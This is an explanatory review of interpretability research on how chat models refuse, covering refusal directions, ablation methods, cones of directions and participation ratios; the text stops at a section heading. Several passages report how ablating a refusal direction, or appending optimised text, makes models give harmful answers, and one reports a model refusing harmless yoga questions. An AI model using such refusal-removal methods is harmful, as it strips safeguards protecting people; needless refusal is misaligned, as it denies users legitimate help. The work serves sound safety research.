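# Low-dimensional decision channels in language models and the validity of ablation measurements

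## How a model's decision is located, removed and measured

A chat model is a large language model that its developers have trained further to hold a conversation and, among other things, to refuse certain requests. Interpretability research tries to work out how such a model turns a request into a reply. In much of this work, researchers remove or replace part of the model's computation and record how the output changes. Removing part of the computation is called ablation.

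Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found in each of 13 open chat models one direction of internal activity whose removal sharply reduced refusals. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reported that the activity of four chat models varies along only about 8 to 15 directions at the point where the reply is about to begin. Such a narrow channel is convenient to study, but it can make measurements misleading. If many things reach the output through the same few directions, disturbing almost any of those directions can change the output, and a clear measured effect is easy to misread.

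Several such misreadings appear in a companion preprint by the same author, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026). Much of the direct evidence about the channel comes from these two preprints, which are part of the same research programme. The companion preprint leaves replication by other groups to future work.

### From a request to a reply

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example request "how to kill the lights in my room?", which is harmless but contains a word, "kill", that also appears in harmful requests. The model processes the request as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still often study, uses 768 numbers per token, while Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open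 chat model, uses 3,584.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer computes two updates and adds them on:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel, which carry information between token positions. At the position of "lights", for example, a head can bring in information about "kill". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Because layers only add, the vector at a position is a running sum of everything that components have contributed there so far. This sum is called the residual stream, a view of the architecture that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that the output of any component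 can influence any later one, even many layers on. Removing one head therefore slightly changes the input to everything downstream of it. The models they studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It outputs one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

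Before the model receives a request, software wraps it in a chat template, which puts a marker that opens the user's turn before the request, and a marker that closes that turn and one that opens the assistant's turn after it. The markers are tokens too, with their own residual streams. The decision token is the last template token before the reply begins, though papers differ slightly in which token they use. Zhao and colleagues use the very last token of the sequence, while Reblitz-Richardson, for most models, uses the one just before the marker that opens the assistant's turn. By this point attention can have gathered information from the whole request, and the contents of the residual stream shape the first word of the reply. That word matters a lot because each model tends to open its refusals with a few stock phrases. "Decision" here means only that the output goes one way rather than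 another, and doesn't imply deliberation.

The results depend on which token position a researcher examines. Zhao and colleagues found that vectors at the end of the request, here the closing question mark, cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those a few template tokens later cluster mainly by whether the model refuses. So a model that wrongly declines to help with the lights may well represent the request as harmless at the question mark and still carry a refusal signal at the decision token.

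### Finding a direction and taking it out

In this literature, a direction is a vector of length one in the space of possible activations. Researchers usually find a direction of interest by taking a difference in means. They take two groups of prompts, such as requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers, and record the residual stream for each prompt at one layer and one position. They then average each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one, which gives the direction r.

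Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, averaging (4, 5, 1) over the refused requests and (1, 1, 1) over the answered ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). This direction captures every average difference between the two groups, so if the refused requests also happen to be longer, r partly reflects request length.

To remove r from an activation h, one computes how far h extends along r and subtracts exactly that much:

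h' = h − (r·h)r

If r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (5, 5, 2), then r·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7r = (4.2, 5.6, 0) from h gives h' = (0.8, −0.6, 2). The third component is unchanged because r is zero there. Since r·h' = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, h' has no component along r.

This replaces the value of r·h with zero, which may not be neutral. In the example, r·h averages 6.4 for refused requests and 1.4 for answered ones. An activation with r·h = 0 lies outside both groups, below the answered one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say more generally that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and rate replacement by the average as slightly more principled.

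Ablation therefore comes in several kinds, which differ in what they put in. Zero ablation inserts zero and mean ablation inserts the average over a set of prompts. Resample ablation inserts the value from some other prompt drawn at random. Applied to the 7 in the example, with equally many refused and answered requests, they give different vectors:

| Kind of ablation | Value along r | Resulting vector |
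|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | (5, 5, 2) |
| Zero | 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 2) |
| Mean | 3.9 | (3.14, 2.52, 2) |
| Resample (drawing a typical answered request) | 1.4 | (1.64, 0.52, 2) |

If requests fall into two tight clusters around 6.4 and 1.4, mean ablation sets the value to 3.9, which hardly any real request produces. Resampling avoids this, but it sometimes draws another refused request, in which case the ablation changes almost nothing.

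All of these apply equally to larger pieces of a model, such as the whole output of an attention head or of a layer.

### What the difference measures

The ablation delta is the outcome with a piece of the model ablated minus the outcome with the model intact. If a model refuses 90 of 100 test requests when intact and 35 after an ablation, the delta is −55 percentage points. The delta measures the effect of the ablation, which may differ from the importance of the piece removed.

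Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing an activation has two effects, only one of which the experimenter wants to measure. The intended effect is to delete information about the prompt that later layers would have used. But the replacement also inserts a value that later layers process like any other. They may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or the mixture of inserted and original activations may be one that never occurred in training, with unpredictable results. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing.

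They also found a way to estimate how much of a delta spoofing accounts for. Of all the fixed values one could insert, some value a* does the least damage to the model's predictions. A value drawn at random, independently of the prompt, does at least as much damage on average, because the average damage over many constants is never below that of the best one. Neither a* nor zero carries any information about the prompt, so any damage that zero ablation does beyond the damage from a* must come from spoofing.

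Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should continue with "John". For the median component, the delta under the best constant was 11.1% of the delta under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. By these figures, about nine-tenths of a typical zero-ablation delta had nothing to do with lost information. This was one small model and one artificial task, and the share could be quite different for refusal in a modern chat model, but the result still makes it hard to treat a raw delta as a measure of importance.

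Refusal scores can also mislead. A common way to score refusals is to search the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues use this score but note that it does not check whether the reply is coherent. If an ablation damages a model so badly that it produces gibberish, its replies will count as non-refusals, so they added a separate measure of harmful content.

### Swapping instead of removing

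Interchange patching, also called activation patching, avoids part of the problem by inserting a value from a carefully chosen prompt. For the running example, "how to kill the lights in my room?", the experimenter writes a second prompt that replaces the lights with a person but otherwise keeps the same wording. A model will presumably refuse this second prompt. The experimenter runs the model on it and saves the activations, then runs the model on the original request and overwrites the activation at a chosen layer and position with the saved one. If the model now refuses the original request, the patched activation was enough to cause the refusal.

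The reverse experiment copies the harmless request's activation into the run on its harmful twin, which tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary for the refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two experiments are not symmetric, and that an activation can be sufficient in one without being necessary in the other.

A patch can replace just the component along r instead of the whole vector, by removing the original request's value and adding the twin's. The arithmetic is the same as in the last row of the table above, but with a chosen partner instead of a random one.

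A patch traces only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence shows where it handles the language. This precision is the method's great advantage over ablation, but it means the twin prompt must be chosen carefully. If the twin is harmful and also ruder, the patch's effects will reflect rudeness as well as harm.

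### Counting dimensions

Claims that a decision channel is narrow rest on a count of dimensions, and the count in use is the participation ratio. It starts from a collection of activations at one position, one for each of many prompts. Statistical software can find the perpendicular directions along which these activations spread out, together with the variance along each. The variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The participation ratio is

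PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four dimensions with the even spectrum 1, 1, 1, 1 have a sum of 4 and a sum of squares of 4, so PR = 4²/4 = 4. If one direction dominates, with the spectrum 97, 1, 1, 1, the sum is 100 and the sum of squares is 9,412, so PR = 100²/9,412 ≈ 1.06. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) interprets PR as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. This number need not be whole. It never exceeds the number of directions with nonzero variance, so *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of matrix rank.

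The decision channel is the small set of directions along which activations vary at the decision token. The evidence for it is a low participation ratio at that token. The ratio depends on the prompts used to collect the activations, and it does not measure how any direction affects the output.

### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

A paper that calls a decision low-dimensional may be making any of three logically separate claims. The variance claim is that activations at some position vary along few directions. The control claim is that changing one direction is enough to change the behaviour. The use claim is that the decision draws on only a small part of what the model represents.

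In a hypothetical model, the decision token carries four numbers. The first is −10 or +10, depending on the length of the request. The other three are flags for violence, fraud and drugs, each equal to 2 if the request touches on that topic and 0 otherwise. The model refuses if any flag is above 1. A quarter of requests touch on none of the topics, and a quarter touch on each one alone. Within each of these groups, half the requests are long and half are short. The variances along the four principal directions are therefore 100, 1, 1 and 0.25, and the participation ratio is about 1.05.

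The variance claim is true of this model, since the length direction holds 98% of all the variance. The use claim is false, because refusal depends on everything the model represents except length, and removing the length direction changes no decision.

Removing a single direction cannot switch off refusal for violence, fraud and drugs all at once. Removing a direction r from requests about violence leaves their violence flag, averaged over long and short requests, at 2(1 − v²), where v is the entry of r for that flag. To bring the average down to 1, v² must be at least one half. The same condition applies to the entries for fraud and drugs, but the squared entries of a vector of length one add up to 1, so at most two of them can reach one half. A single direction can switch refusal on, however, because adding 2 to any flag makes the model refuse everything. The control claim therefore has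 two versions, one about switching refusal off and one about switching it on, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

Real models show the same separation between variance and function. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured how many dimensions six language models need to predict ordinary text. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions carry 90% of the variance and the participation ratio is 1.4. But even the best compression Quemy could construct had to keep 83% of the dimensions to hold perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, within 5% of normal. Across all six models, this figure ranged from 71% to 88%. Pushing the activations along the eight directions of highest variance moved the output about a fifth as far as equally strong pushes in random directions.

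The number of dimensions also depended on the question. Six coordinates were enough to recover how uncertain the model was about the next word, but recovering the full set of predictions took hundreds. Quemy's experiments concern next-word prediction, so they don't show whether refusal is narrow. They do show that a low participation ratio cannot substitute for either of the other claims.

For refusal, a comparable finding comes only from Reblitz-Richardson. In OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the refusal direction ranks in the lowest tenth of directions by how much the activations vary along them. If that ranking also holds at the decision token, the direction that changes refusal is not among the few that make the participation ratio low, and the claims that the channel is narrow and that one direction controls refusal would be about different directions.

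### What a changed outcome can show

The control claim can also be true while the use claim is false, and this combination makes ablations hard to interpret. Suppose thirty features of a request each add a little to one number at the decision token, and the model refuses when the total passes a threshold. Removing that number stops all refusals, which shows that refusal depends on it but not which features contribute to it. Removing one of the thirty features may lower the total without taking it below the threshold, so the delta is zero even though the feature contributes on every request. Ablating an unrelated component may also happen to lower the total, because of the value inserted in its place. Refusals then drop, and a component that normally has no role in them appears to contribute.

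If many influences reach an outcome through a few directions, a change in that outcome after an ablation may not be specific to the thing removed. The usual control is to ablate something random of the same size. Li and Subramani tested whether this control is enough. For six tasks, including addition and school science questions, they picked out the attention heads and MLP blocks that seemed to matter most in each of five models. On most tasks, ablating these components cut accuracy by more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. But ablating the components chosen for a different task cut accuracy by nearly as much. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points under one method of choosing components and 5.4 under another. The sets overlapped heavily, mostly in their MLP blocks. With only the random control, these sets would have been accepted as explanations of the tasks they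 were chosen for. Sets of individual neurons were far more specific to their task, so the problem is partly that whole heads and MLP blocks are too coarse.

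## The single refusal direction and the experiments that found more than one

The best-known evidence that one direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 open chat models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, in five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3). Later researchers found other directions with similar effects, and found that removing one direction from some models left much of the refusal in place.

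### One direction in each of 13 models

For each model, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and computed a difference in means at every layer and every template position after the request. A model with 32 layers and five such positions has 160 candidate directions. They tested the candidates on another 32 requests of each kind and kept the one that best removed refusal when ablated and best produced it when added, while changing little else.

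In the removal test, they ablated this direction and gave the models 100 harmful requests. The intact models refused nearly all of these, and the ablation sharply reduced the refusals. They separately measured harmful content by having Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect it, classify each reply as safe or unsafe. In the addition test, they added the difference in means to the activations for 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

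A further test used 159 harmful requests, each preceded by the developer's default instructions. With the direction removed, three Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 78.0% and 84.3% of the requests, but the Llama-2 models did so for only 22.6% (7B), 6.9% (13B) and 4.4% (70B). Llama-2's default instructions contain explicit safety guidelines. Without the default instructions, the Llama-2 figures rose to between 61.0% and 79.9%, while the Qwen figures hardly changed. So the instructions could keep Llama-2 refusing most requests even without the direction. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the wording of the instructions does not fully explain the difference between the Qwen and Llama-2 models.

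### What "necessary and sufficient" leaves open

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. It is necessary in the sense that removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and sufficient in the sense that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

More than one direction can be necessary and sufficient for refusal in the sense of the two tests. Suppose a model adds two numbers, each equal to 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and refuses when the sum exceeds 1.5. Setting either number to zero lowers the sum for a harmful request to 1, so the model answers. Adding 2 to either number makes the model refuse a harmless request. The two numbers correspond to perpendicular directions, and each direction passes both tests.

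The search also could not have shown how many directions there were, because it kept only the best candidate for each model. Every candidate came from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests. The models refused almost all of the harmful requests, so a direction from this contrast could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more refusal directions in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. They used numerical optimisation, rather than averaging activations, to look for directions that produce refusal when added, remove it when ablated and leave replies to harmless requests unchanged.

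A direction found in this way could remove refusal about as well as the difference in means while doing less damage. On Gemma 2 9B, ablating the optimised direction led to harmful answers on 76.8% of test requests, compared with 79.1% for the difference in means and 0.3% for the intact model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the intact model scored 61.1. Ablating the difference in means lowered the score to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it to 56.7. Averaged over all the models, this drop was 40% smaller with the optimised direction. The usual ablation therefore changes more in a model than is needed to remove refusal.

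Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for cones in which every direction controls refusal. Each cone contains every mixture of several perpendicular basis directions with no negative weights. With two basis directions, it is the quarter-plane between them. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly at five dimensions. The larger Qwen2.5 models seemed to support higher-dimensional cones than the smaller ones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers in the 14B model, 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

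A cone does not by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms, because a cone can surround a single decisive direction. Suppose that refusal depends only on an activation's component along one direction, w, and that four perpendicular directions each have a component of 0.5 along w. Mixtures of these four with no negative weights form a four-dimensional cone, and every mixture of length one has a component between 0.5 and 1 along w. Adding any such mixture therefore pushes the model towards refusal at least half as hard as adding w.

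Ablating a direction requires closer alignment with w than adding one does. If an activation lies along w, ablating one of the four basis directions removes 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of it, while ablating their even mixture removes all of it. On this account, the basis directions at the edges of the cone should fail first under ablation, and adding directions should work for higher-dimensional cones than ablating them. Wollschläger and colleagues report both patterns, the second for the Qwen2.5 models.

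Still, if ablation works at the edges of a four-dimensional cone, either losing a quarter is enough to stop a refusal or the ablation disturbs something else. The second could happen if activations have a large component along a basis direction for reasons unrelated to refusal, because setting that component to zero would then shift the activation along w by much more.

Some evidence also suggests that the directions in a cone complement one another. On Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues ablated several directions from the four-dimensional cone in turn and kept the most effective one for each request. This removed more refusals than randomly sampling the same number of replies with one direction ablated, but the advantage disappeared with many attempts.

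### Directions that do not act through each other

Removing one direction from an activation can change later activations along a perpendicular direction. The component along the perpendicular direction is unchanged at the point of removal, but later layers compute their updates from the altered activation, and those updates may differ along that direction. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated an optimised direction perpendicular to the difference in means, activations in later layers pointed less strongly along the difference in means. Ablating the difference in means likewise made later activations point less strongly along the optimised direction.

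They therefore introduced a stricter condition based on the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer considered. If two directions meet this condition, neither one's effect can come from suppressing the other in those layers.

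Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of one another, and that removed refusal significantly more often than random directions. Each additional direction tended to be less effective than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as they ablated more of these directions together, and with four it exceeded the effect of ablating the difference in means. Combining several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

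This is better evidence for several routes to refusal than the cones are, because a shared dependence on the difference in means would violate the condition. But the directions' effects could still merge near the output, since the search enforced independence only over the first nine-tenths of the layers. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that optimising all the directions towards the same target replies may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

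They also tested whether text alone can influence one of these directions, since an ablation might exploit a direction that no actual request affects. An automated search found text that greatly reduced activity along the first independent direction when appended to harmful requests. The model then gave harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated the direction. But the search also optimised the text to make the model comply, so the 36% can't be attributed to this direction alone.

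### Harmfulness as a separate direction

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal, which the original contrast had mixed. Besides finding the difference in clustering described earlier, they tested models without the template tokens that follow the request, the positions from which Arditi and colleagues had taken their directions. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama-3 8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2 7B and from 100.0% to 85.3% on Llama-2 7B, but all three models still refused most harmful requests.

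The harm direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. Zhao and colleagues found that adding either this direction or the refusal direction to the activations for harmless requests makes the model refuse them. Judged by refusal rates alone, the two directions would therefore seem interchangeable.

To distinguish the harm direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues used a reply inversion task, in which the model had to answer a question about a request with either "Certainly" or "No". A model that judges the request harmful should answer "Certainly", whereas a tendency to refuse favours "No". Adding the harm direction led models to treat harmless requests as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the models' judgement. According to a reply to a reader's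 question about Zhao and colleagues' post, a model that isn't forced to choose between the two answers can give mixed outputs and may ignore the question and decline.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the inversion test on two other models. On Qwen2.5-14B, adding the harm direction flipped 33% of the replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23% in a first run. A second run used additions of matched size and included random directions as a control. This time, adding the harm direction flipped none of the replies and moved them towards "safe". The results therefore support a causal role for the harm direction in only one of the two models.

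Reblitz-Richardson also examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Along the harm direction, the averages for harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart. This direction was nearly perpendicular to a refusal direction computed further downstream (cosine 0.16), but nearly parallel to one computed at the request itself (cosine 0.977), largely because the contrasts used to compute them overlapped there. The apparent separation between the harm and refusal directions therefore depends heavily on where they are computed.

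The harm direction may belong to an earlier stage, where the model represents the request as harmful, and the refusal direction to a later one, where that information affects the reply. Adding either direction would then cause a refusal, but only adding the harm direction would change whether the model judges the request harmful. The results can therefore be explained without two independent controls over refusal.

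### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) assembled 11 sets of requests. Six concerned safety, inappropriate content or professional advice. Two contained requests that asked for things the model cannot do or treated it as a person, two contained requests too incomplete or indeterminate to answer, and one contained harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each set, they computed the difference in means between 32 requests that called for refusal and 32 benign ones.

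On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. The directions from the safety sets were more similar to one another than to those from the incomplete or impossible requests. Some of this variation may come from the topics of the requests rather than from refusal, because a difference in means captures both. Joad and colleagues examine that possibility in their appendices.

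They then added each direction while the model answered 200 test requests. Half of these should be refused and half should not, and the intact model refused half of each group. On Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to between 92% and 100% for requests that should be refused and to between 93% and 100% for the rest. Results were similar on Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, except that the direction from incomplete requests had a much weaker effect. No direction made the models noticeably better at telling the two groups apart.

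Any sufficiently strong push gives a result near 100%, so these figures alone are weak evidence that the directions are equivalent. Joad and colleagues also report that appropriate and inappropriate refusals rose together at lower strengths, which is stronger evidence. The wording did differ between directions. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that it is not human, and the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

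Ablation separated the categories more than addition did. According to Joad and colleagues, ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on incomplete, impossible and similar requests. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets worked more broadly, turning 87.1% of refusals into non-refusals on Qwen, 69.5% on Llama and 81.1% on Gemma.

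Their figures for single categories are hard to reconcile. On the same pooled test, the main safety direction reversed only 12.5% of refusals on Qwen, 14.1% on Llama and 1.8% on Gemma, which seems too few if it nearly eliminates safety refusals. So the size of the leftover is uncertain, but the mixed direction beat every single-category direction on all three models.

Joad and colleagues explain the similar effects with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features. They found a core of features common to all 11 kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to particular kinds. In their view, the directions are different combinations of features that share this core.

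### How different directions can have the same effect

Two coordinates are enough to reproduce most of this pattern. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 2, while the second affects only how it words the refusal. Answered requests lie at (0, 0), dangerous requests at (4, 3) and unanswerable ones at (4, −3). The two differences in means, scaled to length one, are

s = (0.8, 0.6) for dangerous requests

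u = (0.8, −0.6) for unanswerable requests

The cosine between s and u is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so they point in quite different directions. Adding 5s to an answered request moves it to (4, 3), and adding 5u moves it to (4, −3). Both additions make the model refuse, though in different words, because the decision depends only on the first coordinate, which is 0.8 in both s and u.

Ablating s removes all of a dangerous request, which extends 5 along s, but only part of an unanswerable one. The unanswerable request extends 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4 along s, and subtracting 1.4s leaves (2.88, −3.84), which is still above the threshold. An equal mix of the two kinds of refused request gives the direction (1, 0), and ablating that direction stops all refusals.

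| Direction ablated | Dangerous request | Unanswerable request |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3): refuses | (4, −3): refuses |
| s | (0, 0): answers | (2.88, −3.84): refuses |
| u | (2.88, 3.84): refuses | (0, 0): answers |
| Mixed, (1, 0) | (0, 3): answers | (0, −3): answers |

Adding a direction shifts every request by the same amount, while ablating it shifts each request by an amount that depends on its existing position along that direction. Joad and colleagues take the refusals that survive ablation of the safety direction as a sign of additional components. In this example, however, refusals survive even though only one coordinate matters, because s is a poor estimate of that coordinate. The example cannot explain why 13% of refusals on Qwen and 30% on Llama also survived ablation of the mixed direction.

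### Differences between model families

Ablating a single direction removes much more refusal in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson computed a difference-in-means direction for each of several models, ablated it, and measured refusal on harmful requests not used to compute it. Refusal fell from 57.5% to 0% on OLMo-3 and from 100% to 0% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 90.0% to 47.5%, and the model's moral judgements also became less accurate.

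No single direction worked on GPT-OSS-20B. A direction computed at the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and one computed at the last token of the model's reasoning turned none. A third, averaged over the reasoning, removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. A score based on refusal phrases alone could have counted this as a success.

This comparison comes from a single-author preprint, and the method may explain part of the difference between model families. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction throughout the model, whereas Reblitz-Richardson edited only one layer. Later layers can write the direction back into the residual stream, perhaps more in Llama than in the other models. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated the difference in means throughout the model, Llama-3 8B gave harmful answers to 79.7% of test requests and Qwen2.5-7B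 to 69.2%. Llama-3 is an earlier version than Llama-3.1, and a harmful-answer rate is not the same as a refusal rate, but there is no sign in these figures that Llama models in general resist the ablation. The clean result on OLMo-3 also depends on the method, since a second kind of ablation did not abolish refusal there.

### What each view explains

On the single-direction view, many influences may determine whether a model should refuse, but they all affect the reply through one quantity. This explains why Arditi and colleagues could find one effective direction in each of 13 models, why 11 rather different directions have nearly the same effect when added, and why a direction from mixed categories removes far more refusals than a direction from one category. The view is also compatible with a separate harm direction at an earlier stage, and with cones, at least when researchers add the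 directions. If it is correct, the refusals that remain after an ablation reflect a poor estimate of the direction or an incomplete edit.

That explanation is less convincing when many refusals remain after ablation or when the remaining ones follow a pattern. When researchers removed the direction throughout Llama-2, default instructions kept most of its refusals in place. In Gemma 2 2B, directions that barely affected one another's activity had effects that added up. Both results are unsurprising if refusal has several partly separate routes, and so is the failure of any one direction on GPT-OSS. But separate routes alone don't explain why pushing along such different directions changes refusal in nearly the same way. The obvious explanation is that the routes share a core of features. With that addition, the two views differ mainly over whether all the routes pass through the core.

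One could test this by ablating the independent directions while holding the component along the best shared direction at its normal value, including in the last layers. If the model still refused less often, at least one route to refusal would bypass the shared direction.

In the chat models studied here, a single direction describes the effect of adding a refusal-related vector well, but it describes the effect of removing one less reliably. Reblitz-Richardson tried differences in means from three places in GPT-OSS, and none worked. This could mean either that no single direction controls refusal in that model or that one exists but Reblitz-Richardson did not find it by averaging activations.

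## Four models measured at the decision token, and a test that could not detect its target

Reblitz-Richardson's two preprints of September 2026, the main paper on refusal and a companion on measurement errors, cover the same four open chat models: OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Reblitz-Richardson put the decision rules in a public repository before computing the main results, recorded later changes as dated amendments, and released the data behind the confidence intervals. This makes the work easier to check than most, but no other group appears to have repeated it.

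### Participation ratios at the decision token

For each model, Reblitz-Richardson recorded the residual stream halfway through the network for 240 texts (128 for GPT-OSS). The participation ratios at the decision token are much lower than those for the content, meaning the tokens of the text itself:

| Model | Decision token, raw | Decision token, standardized | Last content token | Average over content tokens |
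|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 14.7 | 20.3 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1 | 10.2 | 14.2 | 97.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS | 9.4 | 12.8 | – | – |

Standardizing means dividing each dimension of the residual stream by its standard deviation, so that no dimension counts for more just because its numbers are large. The main paper's range of 8 to 15 mixes the standardized figure for GPT-OSS, 12.8, with raw figures for the other three models. Across all four models, the range is 8.6 to 14.7 raw, or 12.8 to 20.3 standardized. Standardizing changes the ratios only modestly, so a few dimensions with huge values cannot explain why the ratios are low. At OLMo's decision token, the most variable dimension accounts for only 0.2% of the variance.

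Sample size matters too. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* warns that the participation ratio is strongly biased when there are few samples. For normally distributed data, a good approximation is

1/measured PR ≈ 1/true PR + 1/number of texts

With 240 texts, OLMo's 14.7 would correspond to a true value of about 15.7, and Llama's 97.3 to about 164. The bias lowers large ratios far more than small ones, so it shrinks the measured gap between the decision token and the content and cannot have created it.

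Reblitz-Richardson also compares each ratio with a column-shuffle reference. The activations form a table with one row per text and one column per dimension. Shuffling each column separately preserves how much each dimension varies but removes the correlations between dimensions. The ratios at the decision token are only 4% to 8% of the ratios after shuffling, so the dimensions there must be strongly correlated.

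The exact percentages are less informative because they depend on sample size. With 240 texts, the ratio cannot exceed 239. OLMo's ratio of 14.7 is 6.6% of its shuffled-data reference, so that reference is about 223, close to the maximum. More texts would raise the reference and lower the percentage. GPT-OSS has the highest percentage, 8.4%, largely because its sample was about half the size.

### A token that is the same in every prompt

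A simpler explanation for the low ratios is that the decision token and the template tokens just before it are the same in every prompt. The residual stream at the decision token therefore starts from the same vector every time, and differs between prompts only through what attention brings in from the request. At the last content token, the token itself changes from text to text, so the vectors would differ even if attention brought in nothing. The participation ratio should therefore be low at any fixed token near the end of a prompt, whether or not the model decides anything there. Access to the request does not explain the difference, because both positions can draw on all of it, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

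The table gives this explanation some support. Averaging over all the content tokens dilutes the influence of any single word, and it lowers the ratio in all three models with content figures (from 97.3 to 26.7 on Llama). The lowered ratios are still 2.6 to 3.8 times as high as those at the decision token, but averaging cannot remove all the variation that comes from the words themselves, because texts on different topics use different words throughout.

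A participation ratio of about ten is also not unusual. Oskin trained small 12-layer models on web text, without refusal training, and found that the ratio dropped to roughly ten in the middle of the network before rising to 70 or more at the last layer. Those models have only 768 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in OLMo-3, so the ratios are not directly comparable, but they show that a low ratio in the middle layers can arise without refusal training.

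Some evidence counts against this explanation. Reblitz-Richardson measured the ratio within the written reasoning of two models and found 9.7 in OLMo-3-Think, a version of OLMo-3 that reasons before answering, and 5.1 in GPT-OSS. Reasoning text differs from run to run, so identical tokens should not be the cause. But those measurements used only 64 runs, and if Reblitz-Richardson averaged over a stretch of reasoning, the averaging itself would have removed some of the variation between words.

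In GPT-OSS, the main axis of variation at the decision token reportedly separates refused from answered requests, which would tie the channel directly to the decision. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that GPT-OSS's refusal signal lies in the lowest tenth of directions by variance at all four positions where it appears.

One way to separate the two explanations is to end every request with the same neutral sentence and measure the ratio at its last word, where the token is fixed but there is no decision to make. If the ratio fell to about ten there too, the fixed token would be enough to explain the result. If it stayed near the content values and dropped only at the decision token, the case for a decision bottleneck would be much stronger.

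A second comparison would measure the participation ratio at the same token in the base version of OLMo-3, which has learned to predict text but not to refuse. This would show whether the narrowness arose during later training. Reblitz-Richardson extracted a direction from the base model at that token but did not measure the ratio.

Until someone makes such a comparison, "decision channel" refers only to where the narrow variation occurs, because the data do not show that the decision causes it. The measurement problems below depend only on the narrowness, whatever its cause.

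### The projection test on OLMo-3

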